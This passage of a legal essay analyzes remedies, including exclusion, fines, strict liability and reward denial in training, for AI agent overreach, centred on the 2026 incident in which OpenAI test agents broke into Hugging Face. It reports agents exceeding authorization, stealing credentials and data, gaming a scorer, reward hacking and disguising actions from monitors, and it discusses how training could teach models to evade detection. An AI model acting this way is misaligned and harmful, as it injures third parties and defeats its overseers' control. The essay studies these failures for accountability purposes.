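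Companies may respond more strongly than police departments because they keep the money they earn. The wholesaler can also pass the loss on to decision-makers, for example by reducing the bonus of a manager whose agents repeatedly overreach. Those decision-makers would then face the kind of personal consequence that Oaks could not find in policing. The agent itself would still have no stake in the outcome unless its developer created one through rewards in training.

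The New York study is a warning that if a remedy depends on a principal's instructions and logs, some principals will improve those documents without changing how their agents behave. A wholesaler could tell its agent in every prompt not to enter other firms' systems, knowing that the agent often ignores the instruction. Courts and regulators should therefore test what agents do and give little weight to the wording of a policy.

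A new law could also produce better evidence than *Mapp* did. Oaks thought the ideal measure would be the number or rate of illegal searches, but police departments had no such records. If one state adopted an exclusion remedy, researchers could compare agents' logs in that state with logs elsewhere, before and after the law took effect. Companies would need to have kept comparable logs before the change, and an outsider would have to check that the logs were complete.

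Those researchers should also look for excessive caution. Dripps looked for it in policing by measuring how often searches found something, since officers who were too afraid of having evidence excluded would search only when they were almost certain. In Maryland, police found something in just under half of the car searches they made without consent, which is roughly the level of certainty the law requires. The rate fell to 9.8% when he left out finds of small amounts of marijuana. He concluded that the police were not too timid. For AI agents, the equivalent measure would be how many of the actions a company blocks were in fact permitted.

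### Exclusion, strict liability and fines

The table uses the model's figures to compare exclusion with fines and with strict liability for harm. Prevention yields −$1,000 if the gain had no lawful source and $1,000 if the wholesaler could have made the same gain lawfully.

| Rule | Expected result of tolerating overreach | Prevention pays if the gain had no lawful source | Prevention pays if the same gain was available lawfully |
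|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $2,000 | No | No |
| Strict liability for the supplier's $3,000 loss | $1,820 | No | No |
| Exclusion | $800 | No | Yes, without an inevitable-discovery exception |
| Exclusion plus a $35,000 penalty | −$1,300 | Yes | Yes |
| A $55,000 fine alone | −$1,300 | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows are identical because, when the gain is money, exclusion is equivalent to a fine of the same size. A fixed fine is simpler to collect, since no court has to trace the gain, but it stops working when the gain grows. A $55,000 fine would do little to deter a company whose agents could make it $2 million.

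A fine can instead be a multiple of the gain. Polinsky and Shavell cite the federal racketeering statute, which allows fines of up to twice a defendant's gross profits. That would be $40,000 for a $20,000 gain, still less than the $50,000 the wholesaler must stand to lose before prevention pays. A court that also stripped the gain would take $60,000, which is enough. But the court would again face the problem of measuring the gain. Exclusion avoids that problem when a court can order the company to delete a file or retrain a model without first valuing either.

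Strict liability covers cases that exclusion misses, such as when an agent destroys a database and earns nothing. It is also better when the harm is much larger than the gain. An agent that saves its principal $500 by disabling a hospital's backup system might cause $1 million in damage, and taking back the $500 would be almost pointless.

The best combination would take the gain regardless of fault but reserve the added penalty for companies that failed to take reasonable precautions or concealed what they found. The wholesaler would then have a reason to spend $1,000 a month on controls, because doing so would avoid the penalty. If its agent found a way around those controls, the wholesaler would lose only what the agent had wrongly obtained. Monitoring should count as a precaution, so that a company would risk more by failing to monitor its agent than by monitoring it.

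## The remedy applied to the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI earned no revenue from its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, whereas the wholesaler gained goods, money and a price list. An exclusion remedy could have taken mostly copied data and behavior that OpenAI's models had learned.

### What the agents did

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent receives a piece of software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters, the flag. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

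Neither barrier held. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research carried out the investigation at OpenAI's offices.

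In its technical report, OpenAI dates the break-in to July 11–13. The agents took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the agents had also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. On July 20, OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests, and it said so publicly the next day.

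The agents exceeded OpenAI's permission as well as Hugging Face's, and some recognized this. One reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but might still produce a solution, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A few agents refused to take part, but METR found that of 533 agents already established on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

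### Test scores

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those tasks may have no solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. METR understands that OpenAI's version of the test would have accepted such a flag. But the agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed the automated scorer would also check how they had found the flag. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In its first statement in July, OpenAI (2026) had said they were looking for the test's solutions.

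On either account, the attack achieved little for OpenAI. The company reports that the agents did it all for "no improvement on evaluation score."

If the agents had used the shortcut they found earlier to submit ready-made flags for all 198 unsolved tasks, the success rate would have risen by 22 percentage points. The false score would mostly have misled OpenAI itself, which runs the test to learn what its models can do. But a developer that publishes its results to attract customers might welcome the higher number. An exclusion remedy should therefore void the score of any run in which agents overreached. The developer would lose only the cost of running the test again.

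### The copied files

The files were potentially more useful. Source code could show a competitor how Hugging Face's platform works. The agents also downloaded a 731-megabyte private file belonging to a user of CyberGym, a related test. A developer could train a model on such material to raise its scores. OpenAI describes everything the agents did as unintended, but, as with the wholesaler's price list, that is no reason to keep the files.

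Hugging Face replaced at least two of the stolen credentials during its own response, which made the agents' copies useless. OpenAI saved and then removed material that the agents had stored in a stranger's public account on another service. In its August summary, OpenAI did not say whether it had deleted any copies it held of the repositories and datasets.

Deletion by OpenAI would not have been enough, because the agents had put some of the private data on public pages at Hugging Face, and anyone who downloaded it could still have it. A court could order OpenAI to help find those copies, but it could not make the company give up data it no longer controls.

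### Behavior learned from earlier overreach

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and a grader scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make it more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score.

After the attack, OpenAI reviewed the training of the internal research model that led it. During training, one agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it into its answer and received a high score, so training reinforced what it had done. Another agent had to set the time on a social media post, but its interface could not do this, so it took control of the underlying system and changed the time.

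In one training run that contributed to the model, agents probed systems beyond their task more often as training went on. They also engaged more often in the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication, such as sharing data with other agents. OpenAI thinks the reinforced probing may have contributed to the model's later conduct. This part of the account comes only from OpenAI, because METR did not examine how the behavior arose in training.

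A developer can therefore benefit from overreach through the model itself. An agent that has learned to get around obstacles may also be better at legitimate work, and OpenAI notes that people often want an agent to find shortcuts. The same training can make the model harder to trust, so the developer may not want to keep everything it has learned.

The order of events makes an exclusion remedy hard to apply. The July attack happened during evaluations, which measure a model without changing it, so the model learned nothing from the attack unless OpenAI later trained on the records. The model's learning had taken place weeks earlier, mostly in episodes that broke only OpenAI's own rules, and a principal can normally forgive a breach of limits it set itself. Hugging Face would have no claim over the copied software library, even though the habit rewarded in that episode may have contributed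 to the attack.

The claim would be stronger for some other episodes. On May 13, an agent in a training run used someone else's Hugging Face login to look for a file it needed. If that episode earned a reward, OpenAI's model improved by exceeding a third party's permission, and a court could order OpenAI to remove the improvement. Episodes that wronged nobody outside OpenAI need a different rule, which would treat training on known overreach as a failure to take precautions.

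### What OpenAI gave up

In the weeks after the attack, OpenAI withdrew the internal model and related models from use, though no court had ordered it to give up anything. By July 23 it had shut down work involving the model's family and locked the weights, the files that contain a model's parameters. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. It then moved the family's saved versions to restricted storage and removed the copies researchers had been using.

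OpenAI went further than a company that only deletes stolen files, because it included derivative models. The scope resembles the FTC's orders against models built "in whole or in part" from unlawful data. But OpenAI locked the weights away instead of destroying them, and it could decide to unlock them. It also had less to lose than it would have with a commercial product, since it had never planned to release the model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the attack, was already on sale, and customers use it with safeguards that the test had left out.

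OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on the models it intended to release. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* describes a two-week commitment. On August 26, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, and the company reported significant costs and delays to its research.

A pause can cancel a head start, much as court orders do in trade secret cases. But OpenAI based the length of its pause on how long its security work would take. Nobody had estimated how much of a lead, if any, the overreach had given the company.

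### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own evaluation runs, in which it found three incidents, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how a Claude model gained unauthorized access to the real systems of a different organization in each incident. An outside company's test environment was misconfigured and still connected to the internet, so the models did not need to break out of it. Their instructions had stated that they had no internet access.

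Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment consists of a task, the software in which the model attempts it, and the rules for scoring the attempt. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments stayed paused until someone could review them by hand.

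OpenAI locked away a model that had already learned from overreach, whereas Anthropic's pause was meant to stop its models from learning more. Neither measure can replace the other, because a model keeps what it learned in a bad environment after the environment is closed, and a developer that locks away a model can still train the same habits into its successor.

Anthropic had gone further in February, before any of these incidents. While training Claude Mythos Preview, it noticed the model gaming its rewards, for example by adding excessive disclaimers to score well for honesty. Anthropic went back to a version of the model saved before the habit appeared, discarded three days of training and changed the environments. This was a nearly perfect way to exclude a trained benefit, because the model lost everything it had learned from the bad episodes and nobody had to estimate what that was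 worth. Little training was lost because Anthropic noticed the problem within days. OpenAI found much of the rewarded overreach in its own training only when it looked back after the attack.

### Denying the reward during training

A developer could build the remedy into training by giving no reward to an episode that involves overreach, or by discarding the episode. These sound alike but can have different effects. Many reinforcement learning methods compare each attempt's score with the average for the same task, then encourage attempts that beat the average and discourage the rest:

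adjustment = score − average score

Suppose a model attempts a task four times. One attempt solves it properly, two fail within the rules, and one gets the right answer by exceeding its authorization. A correct answer scores 1 and a failure scores 0.

| Attempt | Ordinary scoring | No reward for overreach | Overreach discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper solution | +0.50 | +0.75 | +0.67 |
| Each failure within the rules | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.33 |
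| Overreach | +0.50 | −0.25 | No effect |

Ordinary scoring encourages overreach as much as it encourages honest work. Withholding the reward discourages overreach, while discarding the episode does not change how likely the model is to overreach.

The difference disappears when a task is impossible. If three attempts fail honestly and one succeeds by overreaching, ordinary scoring gives the overreach an adjustment of +0.75. If the overreach earns no reward, all four attempts score zero and the model learns nothing from them, not even that it should have stopped. OpenAI is therefore expanding its use of graders that reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

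The main objection to either rule is that it may teach agents to conceal overreach. Suppose agents overreach in 1,000 episodes and a monitor catches 950. The other 50 keep their reward, so repeated training could make the kinds of overreach that the monitor misses more common. Withholding the reward from the 950 adds to this pressure by pushing the model away from the kinds that the monitor can detect.

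The July attack is some evidence for this worry, because the agents thought they already faced such a rule. They expected the scorer to reject anything an agent submitted after seeing a ready-made flag, and they called such an agent "poisoned". Some warned newcomers not to look at the flags. Others responded by trying to make an illegitimate answer look legitimate instead of giving up on cheating, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

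The rule was imaginary, however, and the model leading the attack had already learned in training that cheating could be rewarded. A model trained from the start under a real rule might behave differently. The agents seem to have been hiding from the automated scorer rather than from people. METR found no case in which an agent's stated reason for altering its record was to deceive a human.

Their attempts partly succeeded. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, METR found clear evidence that agents had disguised some of their actions, though only in small tests. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. The disagreement also matters outside training, because if an agent can alter its own log, a court has one more reason to check that log against the victim's server records.

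Anthropic has tested what happens when nobody excludes the episodes. It trained a model on 80 of its real environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment, attacked simulated outside companies and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. This before-and-after comparison is stronger evidence than the July attack for the claim that rewarding cheating can lead to wider overreach. But Anthropic chose environments with known defects and used another AI model to simulate the results of each action, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training would have this effect.

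If rewarding overreach spreads it and catching it can teach concealment, the safest approach is to remove opportunities for overreach. During a month-long freeze that began in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using for problems including broken tasks and rewards a model could game. It returned them to training only after someone had fixed them. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so the review still had gaps.

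Some overreach will still get through. Anthropic now monitors its higher-risk training environments with a classifier that it modified to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade detection. A developer could also keep a second monitor whose findings never affect the reward. If the first monitor detected less and less overreach while the second detected as much as before, the developer would know that the model was learning to hide overreach from the first.

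### Keeping the evidence

On August 3, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all materials "relating in any way" to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The demand covered any notes an agent had left for later versions of itself about escaping OpenAI's controls. An exclusion remedy would seem to require the opposite, that OpenAI delete what its agents took, and do so as soon as possible. The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* calls such a letter the standard first step before a lawsuit. Alabama followed with a subpoena later that month, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

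The demands to delete the data and to preserve it are both reasonable. Hugging Face's customers don't want anyone at OpenAI to have their data, but investigators cannot establish what the agents took if OpenAI destroys it. A company with something to hide might even welcome an order to delete everything immediately.

Deleting the copied files need not conflict much with preserving evidence. The remedy is meant to stop OpenAI from benefiting, and a file that nobody at the company can open gives it no benefit. An independent custodian could therefore hold one sealed copy while OpenAI deleted the rest, and destroy that copy once the investigations and lawsuits had ended. The four code repositories may not need a sealed copy, because Hugging Face still has the originals and a list of the copied files and their hashes would record what the agents took.

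The model needs slightly different treatment because investigators may want to run it. METR could not query the model that had led the attack, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not either. This lack of access helps with exclusion but makes it harder to find out why the agents behaved as they did. A court could let an independent examiner use the model in a secure facility and bar OpenAI from training anything on the results.

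### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable," because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

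The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) summarizes the state's two legal theories. One is that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, an interference with rights the public shares. The other is that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading customers and the public about its safeguards. Neither theory requires proof that OpenAI intended its agents to attack anyone, so both avoid the main weakness of a hacking claim.

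California wants orders that would change how OpenAI works, restitution, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would come to only $400,000:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

The total could be much higher if the court counted every customer OpenAI had misled. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from its risky practices.

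This demand resembles an exclusion remedy but targets OpenAI's neglect of precautions rather than the attack, which apparently earned nothing and so may have left no profit to surrender. California can more plausibly argue that OpenAI gained from the neglect, since it saved money on monitoring and may have brought products to market sooner. The state would then have to show how much of OpenAI's revenue came from that neglect, which would be much harder than listing the files OpenAI's agents copied. A court might instead value the precautions OpenAI skipped, as the Washington court in *Olwell* valued the labor that the egg company saved.

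OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. Anthropic's incidents support his first point, but a principal can hardly justify keeping a benefit by showing that its competitors' agents overreach too. The published reports are a better argument for leniency. A court setting a penalty should give OpenAI credit for what it reported, but less if it withheld other incidents, as California alleges.

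According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, instead asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing power for building cyber defenses and to release the details of the attack for others to study. This would have helped other potential victims in a way that deleting files cannot, though the request was not based on Hugging Face's loss or OpenAI's gain.

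### What an exclusion remedy would have added

The remedy would most immediately have added outside control over the steps OpenAI took voluntarily. A court could have required OpenAI to certify that it had deleted or sealed every file, as Judge Chesney ordered in the Perplexity case, and let Hugging Face check the list against its own records. The internal model would have stayed locked until a court or an independent examiner agreed to its release, even if OpenAI's priorities had changed.

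An order would also have extended to other models. OpenAI was training several research models in May and June, when agents were using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model broke into OpenAI's own systems. That model came from the same family as Astra, then OpenAI's next planned release, although OpenAI describes the two as distinct models with different later training. The family connection is a good reason to search the training records for episodes like the one on May 13, and to go back to an earlier saved version of any model that earned rewards from them, though it does not prove that Astra learned from anyone's overreach.

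An exclusion order should let OpenAI use the records of the attack for repairs, monitoring and safety tests, but forbid it to reward a model for reproducing what the agents did. OpenAI used the records to build a new test of whether its models will attack outside systems, and it told the maker of the affected software about the flaws its agents had found. Both uses protect other people, so a complete ban would be a mistake. But the records could also be used to train a model to attack better. An outside examiner would have to check how OpenAI uses them, because the same transcript can serve either purpose.

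Even a well-drafted order would have taken little from OpenAI compared with the damage its agents could have done, so most of the deterrence would have had to come from an added penalty for poor precautions. California would have plenty of evidence to support such a penalty. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, staff responding to a security alert traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI discovered a serious compromise of its internal software on July 5 and resumed its cyber tests two days later. It already had monitors that check models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitors' current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.
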